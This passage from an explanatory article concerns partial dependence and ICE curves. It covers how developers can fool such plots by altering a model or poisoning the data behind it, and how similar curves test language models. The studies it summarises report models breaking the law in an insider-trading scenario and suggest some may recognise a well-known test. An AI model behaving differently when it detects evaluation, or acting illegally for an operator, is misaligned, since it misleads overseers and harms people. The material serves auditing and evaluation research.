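- **Plot every ICE curve.** The substitute values then stand out. Showing only the 10th and 90th percentiles of the curves hid most of the evidence, and a more careful attacker might make even the full plot look normal.
- **Check how strongly the features depend on each other.** Guidance for US insurance regulators suggests asking for a table of correlations. The simulation shows that modest correlations in such a table are little reassurance.
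- **Fit a simple additive model to the black box and compare the curves.** A large discrepancy is a reason for suspicion.
- **Use an interpretable model** if it is about as accurate.

They also advise against using partial dependence to show that a model does not discriminate, especially when the developer and the auditor have opposing interests. A direct check is to average the model's outputs over real people in each age or racial group. The attack leaves most of those outputs unchanged, so it can't easily hide a difference between groups. However, the averages also reflect everything else that differs between the groups.

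### Altering the data behind the plot

Partial dependence also depends on which cases are averaged, so a developer can change the plot without changing the model. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, automated this with a search that adjusted columns of the data other than the plotted feature until the plot came close to a chosen target. For a model that predicted heart disease, changing resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate could make the plot for age either rise or fall. Changing three columns could make the model appear to ignore a patient's sex or to depend on it suspiciously.

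The changes to the data were hard to notice. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the columns differed from the originals by an average of 0.027 or less. If that average covers all 13 columns, most of which did not change, the altered ones differed by considerably more.

They also searched for the largest change they could make to the shape of the age plot for different kinds of model. On the heart data, the single decision tree's curve changed the most, typically by about 0.03 in predicted probability. This is small, but it can reverse the direction of a nearly flat curve. A linear model's curve hardly changed, because without interactions the choice of cases can only raise or lower it.

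Baniecki and colleagues conclude that more complex models are more vulnerable to attack, and advise against explaining very complex ones with partial dependence. Boosted trees fit this pattern on the heart data, where the possible distortion grew steadily as the number of trees rose from 10 to 320. But random forests became less vulnerable as trees were added, so the number of trees alone is a poor guide to vulnerability. Baniecki and colleagues recommend attacking one's own plot several times to see how far it can move, because different runs sometimes ended in opposite curves.

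The data-poisoning attack works only if the auditor has to accept the developer's data. An auditor who draws the plot from independently collected cases avoids this attack, but an altered model can still mislead them because it returns its substitute values whoever supplies the data. The curve of a single real applicant is computed without other cases, so poisoned data cannot change it. An altered model can change that curve only where the path leaves the inputs that the model classifies as real.

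## Is an odd curve the fault of the model, of the data, or of neither?

When the first loan applicant's income rises from 50 to 60 thousand, the score falls from 0.50 to 0.45. The curve describes the model's behavior correctly, but it doesn't show why the model learned this dip. The training data may include so few borrowers near 60 thousand that a handful of defaults produced the dip by chance. The dip may also come from the type of model, because some methods tend to produce jumps or wiggles.

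Or perhaps borrowers near 60 thousand really did repay less often. Suppose the lender's staff used to screen every applicant earning less than 55 thousand and reject the weakest. The remaining borrowers below 55 thousand would be unusually reliable, and the old checks would explain the dip. Or suppose a tax credit ends at 55 thousand, so a household earning slightly more has less to spend. The dip would then be a correct prediction, and neither the model nor the data would need fixing.

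| Cause of the dip | Refitting on resampled cases | Refitting with another type of model |
|---|---|---|
| Too few borrowers | Dip comes and goes | Dip often disappears |
| Type of model | Dip stays | Dip disappears |
| Old checks by staff | Dip stays | Dip stays |
| End of a tax credit | Dip stays | Dip stays |

The last two rows are the same, so refitting can't distinguish the old checks from the tax credit. To tell them apart, the analyst has to find out how the lender chose its borrowers or get data from before the checks began.

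### Chance and the type of model

The quickest check for chance is to count the cases near the bend. If there are none, the curve shows only how the model fills a gap in the data. Suppose 40 borrowers earned about 50 thousand and another 40 earned about 60 thousand, and roughly half of each group repaid. The difference between the two repayment rates has a standard error of about 0.11, so a dip of 0.05 could easily be chance. With 4,000 borrowers in each group, the standard error is about 0.011, and the same dip is more than four standard errors.

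The bootstrap is a more direct check. The analyst draws a new training set of the same size at random from the old one, allowing repeats, then retrains the model and redraws the curve. After 100 rounds, the spread of the curves shows how much the dip depends on which cases were in the data. New data would be a stronger test, because each case has a 63% chance of being in any resample, so a dip caused by one odd borrower could still appear in almost two-thirds of the curves.

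To check whether an odd curve comes from the type of model, the analyst trains several types on the same data. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) did this with house prices in 506 areas around Boston, using a random forest, gradient boosting and BART. The partial dependence plots suggested that air pollution hardly affected prices until nitric oxides reached about 0.67 parts per ten million, where prices dropped. Only the BART curve also behaved strangely between 0.6 and 0.7, so that oddity probably comes from BART. The agreement about the drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three methods use trees, which can easily produce a jump at a threshold.

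For a model of the fuel economy of 398 cars, the three methods gave curves for acceleration that differed even in direction, so there is little reason to trust the direction shown by any of them.

Both the bootstrap and the comparison of models require the training data. An auditor who can only query a finished model can find the dip but usually can't tell which of the four causes produced it.

### Pneumonia and asthma

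*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system, which learned readable rules, had learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

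The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without that treatment, they would have been at much higher risk. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They could have corrected for asthma, but they couldn't know what else the networks had learned, so they decided not to use them on patients. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma, because they could fix it by changing a single weight. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* retells this as a story about a black-box model, but the readable rules exposed the problem.

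Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, which has 14,199 patients and 46 features. About 11% of the patients died. They trained an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature:

log-odds of death = constant + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₄₆(*x*₄₆)

They then added ten terms for pairs of features. The AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of death divided by the probability of survival, so adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

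In an additive model, the plotted curve is part of the model. If a feature appears in no pair, its curve on the log-odds scale has the same shape for every patient, so averaging hides no differences between them. Changing the curve changes the model. Caruana and colleagues could remove the asthma effect by setting its term to zero, or redraw the term's curve so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one leaves the average log-odds unchanged.

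An expert still has to use medical judgement to decide how far to raise the curve, because the data contain little information about how asthma patients fare without intensive care. Other curves may also carry part of the same pattern. The model had learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, and that nobody had noticed because the rule-based system had no rule about it.

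Whether the asthma curve is a fault depends on what the model is for. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) said the original model was good for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict what will happen under the usual care, and under that care patients with asthma did die less often.

### Bends in the age and heart-rate curves

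The same model's age curve is roughly flat from 18 to 50, rises until the late 80s and then levels off. Its value is −0.27 below age 50 and 0.35 at 86, so with all else equal, and leaving aside the paired terms, the odds of death are about 1.9 times as high at 86 as below 50. The curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100.

Caruana and colleagues retrained the model on 100 resamples and used the spread as error bars. The drop after age 100 is probably noise, because the data include very few patients over 95 and the error bars are wide enough that the true risk could be constant. The jump at age 86 is uncertain for a similar reason.

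The jump at 67 has tighter error bars. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement at around 65 may have changed people's activity, health insurance or willingness to seek care early. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the jump comes two years later. They also fitted an additive model with smooth curves, which lacked this fine detail. That model was less accurate, so they think much of the extra detail in the tree-based version is real. But a difference in overall accuracy can't show that any particular jump is real.

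Counting cases also explained the shape of the heart-rate curve, which showed high risk at very low and very high rates but was flat from 40 to 120. The data had no patients with a recorded rate in that range. For 91% of patients the recorded rate was 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The flat stretch therefore gives no information about how risk changes between 40 and 120.

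### Jumps at treatment thresholds

Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, but treatment can also change the shape of a measurement's curve. Doctors often start a treatment when a test result passes a round number. The table uses invented risks of death to show how this can produce a peak in the curve for a blood test where higher values are worse.

| Test result | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
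| Risk without treatment | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Risk with treatment | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Observed risk if treatment starts at 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Both underlying risks rise steadily, but the observed risk falls from 0.20 to 0.15 when treatment begins. A model that fits these data well will learn this drop. The treatment would also have helped patients with results of 3 and 4, so the peak is a sign that doctors should start earlier. If doctors followed the threshold only loosely, the sharp drop would become a gentler hump.

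In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues looked for such shapes in real data. They first trained additive models on the pneumonia data. In these models, a history of asthma lowered the predicted odds of death by 20%, and a history of chest pain lowered them by more than 30%. For a patient who would otherwise have an 11% risk, asthma lowers the prediction to about 9%. They report that the choice of model made little difference to these effects, as expected for a pattern that comes from the data (see the table at the start of this section).

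The pneumonia curves also bent near round numbers. Predicted risk jumped as systolic blood pressure fell below 80. It rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, went from 30 to 40 mg/dL, and then levelled off. It fell when creatinine, another waste product, exceeded 5 mg/dL, although such levels indicate severe kidney trouble.

They then automated the search with two tests:

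- **For jumps.** Replace the jump with a straight slope between the neighbouring points, and compare how probable the recorded outcomes are under each version. If the test uses the same patients as the training, the fitted jump has an advantage, so resampling is important here too.
- **For reversals.** Look for places where the slope changes sign. They kept only peaks, because a valley usually marks a healthy range, as in the potassium example.

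They applied the method to three versions of MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records from one hospital, each with between 24,509 and 76,540 hospital stays. In all three, predicted risk rose when blood sodium went above the healthy range, then fell after 150 mEq/L, and was lower for patients above 155 than for those at 145. In the newest version, use of water and electrolyte replacement also increased at about 150.

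This match with treatment records is the most useful evidence in the study, because it comes from outside the risk curve. If treatment caused the reversal, treatment use should change at the value where the curve bends, and it does. But the match doesn't prove that treatment was the cause, and Lengerich and colleagues say a definitive answer will take prospective studies.

In the newest data, the creatinine curve showed the highest risk at 3 to 5 mg/dL and a sharp fall above that, while the use of continuous dialysis increased at 3 and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that dialysis lowered the risk of the sickest patients and might help others with lower creatinine. However, very high creatinine is also common in people who have been on dialysis for years, and many of them may be in intensive care for something less dangerous than sudden kidney failure. The curve would then fall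 even if extra dialysis did nothing. Analyzing long-term dialysis patients separately from those with sudden kidney failure would help to settle which explanation is right.

In the oldest MIMIC data, risk jumped at ages 50, 55 and 60. These jumps were smoother in later versions, though the rise at 80 remained. The steep rise in risk with blood urea nitrogen also shrank. Better treatment is a likely reason for both, but changes in which patients reached intensive care could have had the same effect.

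### Changing a person's recorded race

In the recidivism example, the effect of changing only a prisoner's recorded race varied with time served and changed sign. The model, a support vector machine, therefore uses recorded race and its interaction with time served.

The example comes from a search for the largest gaps, so it may not be typical. Inouye and colleagues didn't investigate why the model learned the reversal. Part of the reversal could be noise if few prisoners of one race had served very long sentences.

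Inouye and colleagues suggest that finding no large gap in any such curve is evidence that the model is not biased. That claim is too strong, because other features can carry information about race. Suppose two groups commit the same number of crimes, but police arrest members of group B more often, so they average three previous arrests and members of group A average one. One model predicts a risk of 0.10 plus 0.05 for each previous arrest. A second model makes the same prediction but subtracts 0.10 for members of group B.

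| | Change in risk when recorded group changes from A to B | Average risk of group B minus group A |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests only | 0 | 0.10 |
| Arrests and group | −0.10 | 0 |

The first model passes the test perfectly although it gives group B a higher risk for the same behaviour, while the second removes that difference and fails. Some people would object to the second model because it treats two people with the same record differently, which the law may forbid. We can't use the curve to choose between these two ideas of fairness. It also can't show whether the training records measure crime or only arrests and convictions, or what a court does with the predictions.

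### When a curve shows cause and effect

So far, the question has been where the model's behaviour came from. People often want to go further and use the curve to predict what would happen in the world if somebody changed the feature. Zhao and Hastie noticed that partial dependence has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, a method that Judea Pearl introduced in 1993 for estimating causal effects from data without an experiment:

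average outcome if we set the feature to *t* = average over *c* of E[*Y* | *t*, *c*]

Here *Y* is the real outcome, *c* stands for the other features, and E[*Y* | *t*, *c*] is the mean outcome among cases with those values. If the model predicts that mean accurately, replacing it with *f*(*t*, *c*) gives the partial dependence at *t*.

The formula gives the causal effect only if the other features meet the back-door criterion, which has two parts:

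1. None of the other features is an effect of the one being changed.
2. The other features block every back-door path, which is a chain of causes that links the feature to the outcome through an arrow pointing into the feature. In practice, this usually means that they account for all the common causes of the feature and the outcome.

Family wealth, for example, may raise both a person's income and their chance of repaying a loan. If the data don't record wealth, the income curve includes some of its effect, however accurate the model is. Including more features is not always safer, because controlling for a feature that two others both affect can create a misleading link between those two.

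Zhao and Hastie say that a causal interpretation requires an accurate model, knowledge of the causal structure and a suitable plot. They say such plots can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace an experiment or a careful observational study. The data must also contain enough cases with the combinations of input values used in the average.

Even a valid causal reading of a curve holds only while the rest of the system stays the same. If the criterion held for asthma in the pneumonia data, the curve would correctly show that having asthma lowered the risk of death in hospitals that sent such patients to intensive care. But if a hospital started sending these patients home because of the curve, they would no longer get the intensive care that lowered their risk.

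### Letting other features change too

The first part of the criterion often fails because changing one feature changes others. For example, in a plain scatter plot of the Boston data, house prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres. In the random forest's ICE plot, which fixes crime and the other features, predicted prices fall with distance, and most of the fall is very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people would pay more to live near the centre if everything else were equal, but that crime may be higher there.

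In *Causal Dependence Plots*, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen propose a plot that includes such indirect effects. The analyst supplies a causal model of how each input feature responds when another changes. For each case and each value of the chosen feature, the analyst uses this model to calculate what the other features would become, then feeds the result to the black box and averages the outputs. Each case's curve is a diagnostic curve, but its path through the input space can bend as the other features respond.

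In their example, parental income *P* is spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, in arbitrary units. It affects school funding *F*, and both affect graduates' starting salary *S*. Apart from random noise,

*F* = 2*P*³ and *S* = *F* − *P*²

Suppose a trained model has learned the second equation exactly, so *f* = *F* − *P*². The average funding is 1.69, so the partial dependence curve is 1.69 − *P*², which always falls. If funding responds to income, the curve is 2*P*³ − *P*², which falls to its lowest point, slightly below zero, at *P* = 1/3 and then rises steeply.

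| Parental income | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted salary, funding fixed | 1.69 | 1.44 | 0.69 | −0.56 |
| Predicted salary, funding responds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 |

Both rows are correct for the same model. The first shows the direct effect of parents' income on the prediction, and the second shows the total effect. A reader who took the first for the total effect would wrongly conclude that having richer parents lowers the predicted salary.

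A real model can add its own errors. When Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on data from these equations, its partial dependence on income rose slightly, although the true direct effect falls. Income and funding are closely linked in the data, which makes it hard for a model to learn their separate effects.

A similar reversal appeared in measurements of proteins in human cells. As the level of a protein called PKA rose, the predicted level of another protein fell according to partial dependence, ALE and SHAP. But that predicted level rose when the other proteins could respond as the causal model specified.

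Loftus and colleagues prove that ICE and partial dependence plots always show a direct causal effect on the model's output. This result is much weaker than the back-door formula because it applies only to the prediction, not to the real outcome. It holds without any assumptions about what causes what.

The total effect depends on causal assumptions, and a wrong causal model gives a misleading plot. One safeguard is to draw the curve under several plausible causal models and show the range. For example, if nobody is sure whether parental income affects school funding, the plot can cover both possibilities.

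The method can also show how predictions depend on a variable the model never receives. In the arrests example, the first model has no input for group. But if the causal model includes the effect of policing on arrests, changing the group from A to B raises the average prediction by 0.10, an effect that the simple change of record missed. For this reason, Loftus and colleagues warn that partial dependence can hide the full extent of discrimination. People still have to agree on which causal routes from group to prediction are unfair.

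### Do people read the curves correctly?

These distinctions are all easy to miss on a plot. Inouye and colleagues left a user study to future work. Caruana and colleagues used graphs even for yes-or-no features because they found graphs intuitive and because some users are less comfortable with numbers. Those reasons come from their own experience, not from a measurement of what readers understood.

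The evidence from earlier sections is also limited. Three oncologists confirmed that a glitch in a breast-cancer model was an anomaly, but a search had already found it for them, and noticing a fault among dozens of ordinary curves is harder. Goldstein and colleagues' test with artificial plots checks whether viewers can tell a real pattern from noise, but not whether they then draw the right conclusion about the model.

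An article in ACM Queue argues that researchers should treat explanation methods only as "potential diagnostics" until they have tested the methods on specific tasks with their intended users. It recommends starting with simpler tools, and cites a study of people making decisions with AI in which showing the model's confidence was competitive with dedicated explanation methods.

A suitable test of diagnostic curves would give people several models, some with planted faults, and ask which ones they would use. One group would see the curves and another only the accuracy figures. The models should include a correct curve that looks strange, such as the one for potassium, and a smooth curve that is wrong for its purpose. If the test contained only faulty dips, people could do well by rejecting any curve with a bend.

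## Can such curves be drawn for language models?

A language model takes text as input, so an analyst who wants to vary a loan applicant's income has to write the income into a prompt. The analyst might describe the application in a few sentences, give the income as 40 thousand, and ask whether the lender should approve the loan. The analyst then changes the figure to 50 thousand and asks again, with every other word unchanged. The analyst is still varying a single feature, but the curve now also depends on the wording of the rest of the prompt.

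The output also differs, because language models usually choose each word at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can get a yes one time and a no the next. To find one point on the curve, the analyst sends the same prompt many times and records the share of replies that are yes. If the true rate is *p*, the share among *n* replies has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.05 for a rate of 0.5 and 100 replies. The difference between two such points has a standard error of 0.07, so a dip of 0.05 could easily be chance. Reducing that standard error to 0.025 takes about 800 replies per point, or 4,000 for five incomes, whereas the lender's model needed only five queries.

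### Patients written as sentences

In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated 20,000 imaginary patients with 20 features each and described every patient in sentences. They used three older models, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked each model ten times for each patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They then fitted a linear regression to each model's replies.

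Most features moved the predicted risk in the same direction in all three models, but a few did not. A higher waist-to-hip ratio is an established risk factor, and its coefficient was 3.95 for Claude, 0.43 for GPT-4 and −0.31 for Gemini, although Gemini's was not distinguishable from zero. Higher uric acid raised the predicted risk in Claude and GPT-4 but lowered it in Gemini.

In a second experiment, the models estimated how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. For patients of the same age, sex and creatinine level, GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher if the prompt described the patient as Black instead of White. The difference was 22.7% for Claude and 0.8% for Gemini. A formula from 2009 similarly raised estimates for Black patients by 15.9%. Medical societies have since dropped this adjustment because it had no biological basis.

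A regression of this kind gives one average slope per feature, so it would miss a dip like the one in the loan curve. It also smooths over the clustering of the models' kidney estimates around particular values. Because of this clustering, a curve for a single patient would probably have flat stretches and jumps, even if the model had learned a smooth relationship.

### Three agents facing higher stakes

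Some quantities, such as the stakes of a decision, are harder to write into a prompt than income is. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) varied the stakes in three invented situations where an AI agent must decide whether to act and either choice is defensible.

| Situation | Action counted | Lowest stakes | Highest stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical leak, with orders to wait for legal review | Entering a code to intervene | A contained breach | A poisoned wildlife reserve and nearby school |
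| Confused elderly customer who earlier declined an upgrade | Recommending the upgrade | A trivial extra fee | Half the monthly pension |
| Customer asking about a financial firm's data policy | Giving the answer instead of a link | Name and email address | Financial and medical records |

Each situation had five levels of stakes, and Libert and colleagues wrote each level in five ways that kept all the numbers and morally relevant facts the same. They ran each of the 25 versions 100 times on each of nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each situation, they also ran 1,000 trials per model on versions with an added fact that made one choice clearly right, such as a manager's permission to intervene. The total was 10,500 trials per model.

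They wanted to know whether a model's choices follow any consistent policy, without saying which policy is right. They scored each model on four properties:

- **Stability:** the rate of taking the action is the same for all five wordings.
- **Monotonicity:** as the stakes rise, the rate moves in one direction or stays level.
- **Decisiveness:** the rate is close to 0 or 1.
- **Pareto viability:** the model makes the right choice when the added fact settles the matter.

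The overall score for each situation is the geometric mean of the four, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Averaged over the three situations, it ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6.

### Scoring monotonicity from rates

Suppose a model recommends the upgrade at these rates, each averaged over the five wordings:

| Level of stakes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
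| Rate | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Change from the previous level | | −0.16 | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.10 |

The monotonicity score is the net change from the first level to the last divided by the total movement along the way. Here the net change is 0.66 and the total movement is 0.86, so the score is 0.77. A curve that never reverses direction scores 1, and one that ends where it started scores 0. Because the score is a ratio, it does not depend on how far the rates move overall, unlike the distance to the closest monotonic curve.

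Noise adds to the total movement, so Libert and colleagues subtract the amount it would add on average if the true rate were the same at every level. With 500 replies per level, that amount is about 0.066 here, and subtracting it raises the score to 0.83. This correction is too large for this curve, because when the true change is as large as 0.30, noise makes the measured change too small about as often as too large and so adds almost nothing to the total. The uncorrected score of 0.77 is therefore the better estimate.

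For flat curves the correction is often too small, because it subtracts only the average effect of noise, and the actual effect exceeds that average in roughly half of all flat curves. Suppose the rates are 0.50, 0.53, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.50, each with a standard error of about 0.022. The true rate could easily be 0.50 throughout. But the total movement is 0.18, well above the correction of 0.076, and the curve ends where it began, so the score is 0. Deviations of three percentage points therefore get a far worse score than a clear reversal at the highest stakes.

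Only five of the 27 pairs of model and situation scored below 0.9. Every model scored 1 on the chemical leak, so all five were in the other two situations. Noise may well partly explain Llama 3.3's score of 0.57 on the data-policy question, where most models' rates were fairly flat and close to 0.5.

In the upgrade scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 96% at the lowest price to 2% at the highest. GPT-5.4's rate fell until the fourth level, then rose when the upgrade cost half the customer's pension. A model can also score high for monotonicity without responding to the stakes, because a constant rate is perfectly monotonic. Several models, for example, intervened in the chemical leak almost every time, however small it was.

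### The same situation in other words

How often the models took the action varied far more with wording than it did in these reversals. At the same level of stakes, the rates for different wordings of the same situation differed by up to 99 percentage points. The largest gap was above 50 points for eight of the nine models.

In a separate experiment, Libert and colleagues used a published scenario about insider trading to test which kinds of rewording matter. Llama 3.3 broke the law in 0% of trials with some company names and in 88.7% with others. Across the four models that ever broke the law, rewriting the sentences had the largest effect, while changing the stock's ticker symbol or the manager's name had much less. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS did not break the law in any of 27,000 altered trials. They may be more principled, or they may have learned to recognize a well-known test.

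Averaging over the wordings can hide reversals, much as averaging over loan applicants did. With two wordings, the rates might be as follows:

| Level of stakes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Second wording | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |

The stability score would fall because the wordings give different results, but it would not show that both curves turn back. A company that deploys an agent uses one prompt, so it needs the curve for that prompt. The trials already contain five separate curves for each model and situation, although these are noisier than the average because each point has only 100 replies.

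Decisiveness has a similar problem. If three wordings always lead to the action and two never do, the average rate is 0.6 and the decisiveness score is 0.04, even though the model always gives the same answer to any given prompt. Six of the nine models scored below 0.20 on the data-policy question, and Libert and colleagues conclude that the same prompt gets opposite answers about half the time, but this doesn't follow from the score alone. For Llama 3.3, combining the stability and decisiveness scores suggests that about a fifth of the variation came from differences between wordings and the rest from randomness in the replies to the same prompt, so their conclusion is roughly right in that case.

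The randomness also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Libert and colleagues used 0.7 for the main experiment. In the insider-trading scenario, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of trials at a temperature of 0, in 53.3% at 0.6, and less often at higher temperatures. Repeated batches of 300 trials at the same setting differed by 3 to 10 percentage points. Lowering the temperature to 0, where a model should always pick the most likely word, did not reduce these differences.

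### Should higher stakes always push the same way?

Libert and colleagues note that in the upgrade scenario, recommending the upgrade may help the customer when it costs almost nothing but does harm when it costs half the pension. Despite this shift, a sensible recommendation rate falls throughout, quickly or slowly, because each price increase weakens the case for the sale. GPT-5.4's rise at the top level therefore remains hard to justify.

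It is less clear that the curve for the chemical leak should be monotonic, even though every model passed. A larger spill is a stronger reason to intervene, but a mistaken intervention may also do more harm, which is a reason to leave the decision to a person. An agent could reasonably ignore a trivial leak, act on a moderate one and call for help with a disaster, so its rate of intervening would rise and then fall. The analyst can demand monotonicity only if increasing the quantity strengthens the reasons on just one side.

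The score also counts movement in either direction, so an agent that recommended the upgrade more often as the price rose would score 1. Libert and colleagues chose this because they did not want to assume which choice was right. But few people would dispute that a higher price should make the agent recommend the upgrade less often, so a one-sided test would be better there, as it is for income.

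They conclude that no tested model has a coherent policy across the three situations, and suggest that such agents may not be the kind of thing people can align with human values at all. The wording results support the first claim well. The second claim extrapolates far from three scripted situations with one decision each, and several models scored close to 1 on the chemical leak.

### Testing answers that nobody can check

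Fluri and colleagues argued in 2023 that the same approach can test a model even if it becomes better than people at some task. Nobody could then tell whether a particular answer is right, but people could still notice when two answers contradict each other, which means at least one of them is wrong.

One test used forecasts, because the correct answers did not exist yet. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo predicted 50 quantities for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. Each quantity can only move in one direction over time, as with the number of people who have ever climbed Everest, which cannot fall. By the rank-based score described earlier, 16% of GPT-4's curves and 42% of GPT-3.5-turbo's strongly violated this constraint.

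That threshold is lenient. Suppose a model predicts more climbers by 2032 than by 2028 and still more by 2036, but its forecast for 2040 lies between those for 2028 and 2032. Such a fall is impossible, yet the curve scores only 0.15, below the cut-off of 0.2. The share of curves with any impossible fall was therefore probably higher than the reported figures.

In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real defendants, based on a short description of each. Fluri and colleagues then made the criminal records better or worse, for example by adding earlier crimes or changing a misdemeanour to a felony. For 78 defendants (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. This reversal was possible only for defendants who were first denied bail, so the share among them was higher than 5%.

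Fluri and colleagues also tested chess engines, which play better than any person. A position without pawns or castling has the same value however the board is rotated or mirrored, so the correct curve is flat. Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In a random sample of 200,000 positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

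A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions with the largest disagreements and keeps the worst results, found large failures more often than random sampling did. With the engine at a stronger setting, the difference exceeded 0.75 in 0.01% of random positions and 0.09% of those from the search.

### Are newer forecasts more consistent?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, scored contradictions by how much a bettor could earn from them. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, someone can bet against both forecasts and profit whatever happens. Under their rules, that profit is about 0.01. If the two probabilities are 0.01 and 0.89, the sum is also off by 0.10, but the profit is about 0.06, because the same gap matters more when an event is nearly certain or nearly impossible. Small random differences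 between replies add very little to this score, so it tolerates noise better than a rule that counts every violation.

More consistent models also tended to make more accurate forecasts. For some checks on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. But making a model more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions between related questions. It did better on the checks built into it, but it did no better on other checks and its forecasts were no more accurate.

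In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues had more success by using the reasoning behind the forecasts as well as the numbers. Their GPT-5.1 system separately answered each question in groups of related questions, such as the two about a candidate's winning margin. They then trained a smaller model to read all the answers and reasoning together and revise the probabilities. Violations of monotonicity fell by 82.5%, and the mean squared error of the forecasts fell by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% without the reasoning.

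Averaging ten runs of the original system reduced the monotonicity violations by 53%. At least half of them therefore came from random variation between replies, so a single set of forecasts makes such a model look less consistent than it is. Averaging still left 47% of the violations, which is too many to ignore.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports more favourable results, with most models already handling nested and mutually exclusive outcomes correctly. How the questions are asked may explain part of the disagreement. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, for example, the untrained model's violations all disappeared when it was given the related questions together.

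### Fitting a threshold and a slope

When a model answers yes or no, two numbers can summarize its curve: the point at which it switches answers and how sharply it switches. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses these numbers to study when models choose to act. Two models can have similar accuracy but opposite tendencies. On one test of whether to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b was 65% accurate and rarely called it, while Phi-3.5-mini was 64% accurate and called it most of the time.

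Their questions describe an object, its condition and a tool, and ask whether using the tool would be wise. The evidence for using the tool is how many steps closer to normal it brings the object. For example, suppose a humidifier adds two steps of moisture and an industrial dehumidifier removes three. A very dry room is two steps below normal, and a dangerously wet one is three steps above.

| | Very dry room | Dangerously wet room |
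|---|---|---|
| Humidifier | +2 | −2 |
| Industrial dehumidifier | −3 | +3 |

The humidifier takes the dry room from two steps away to zero, for a score of +2. It takes the wet room from three steps away to five, for a score of −2. The right answer is yes whenever the score is positive. Dong and colleagues put 1,880 such questions to 44 open models and fitted a logistic curve to each model's answers:

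rate of yes = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*u* − *τ*)))

Here *u* is the evidence, *a* is the slope, and *τ* is the amount of evidence at which the model answers yes half the time. With *a* = 0.5 and *τ* = 2, the model needs stronger evidence than the rule requires, and its rate of yes answers is 0.18 at *u* = −1, 0.38 at +1 and 0.62 at +3.

Within most model families, larger models had steeper slopes. For Qwen3, the slope rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The thresholds followed size less closely. For example, two versions of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models whose threshold Dong and colleagues could estimate well, 18 had a positive one, so most models said yes too rarely.

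However, the models' answers did not follow a logistic curve. The rate of yes answers jumped between −1 and 0 and was nearly flat on both sides, and no model answered yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. For nine of the 21 models, the rate never reached one half, so the fitted threshold marks a crossing that does not occur in the data. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the sign and ranking of the thresholds. Each point also averages over questions about different tools and objects, so the flat stretches do not show how a model responds to one object as its condition gets worse.

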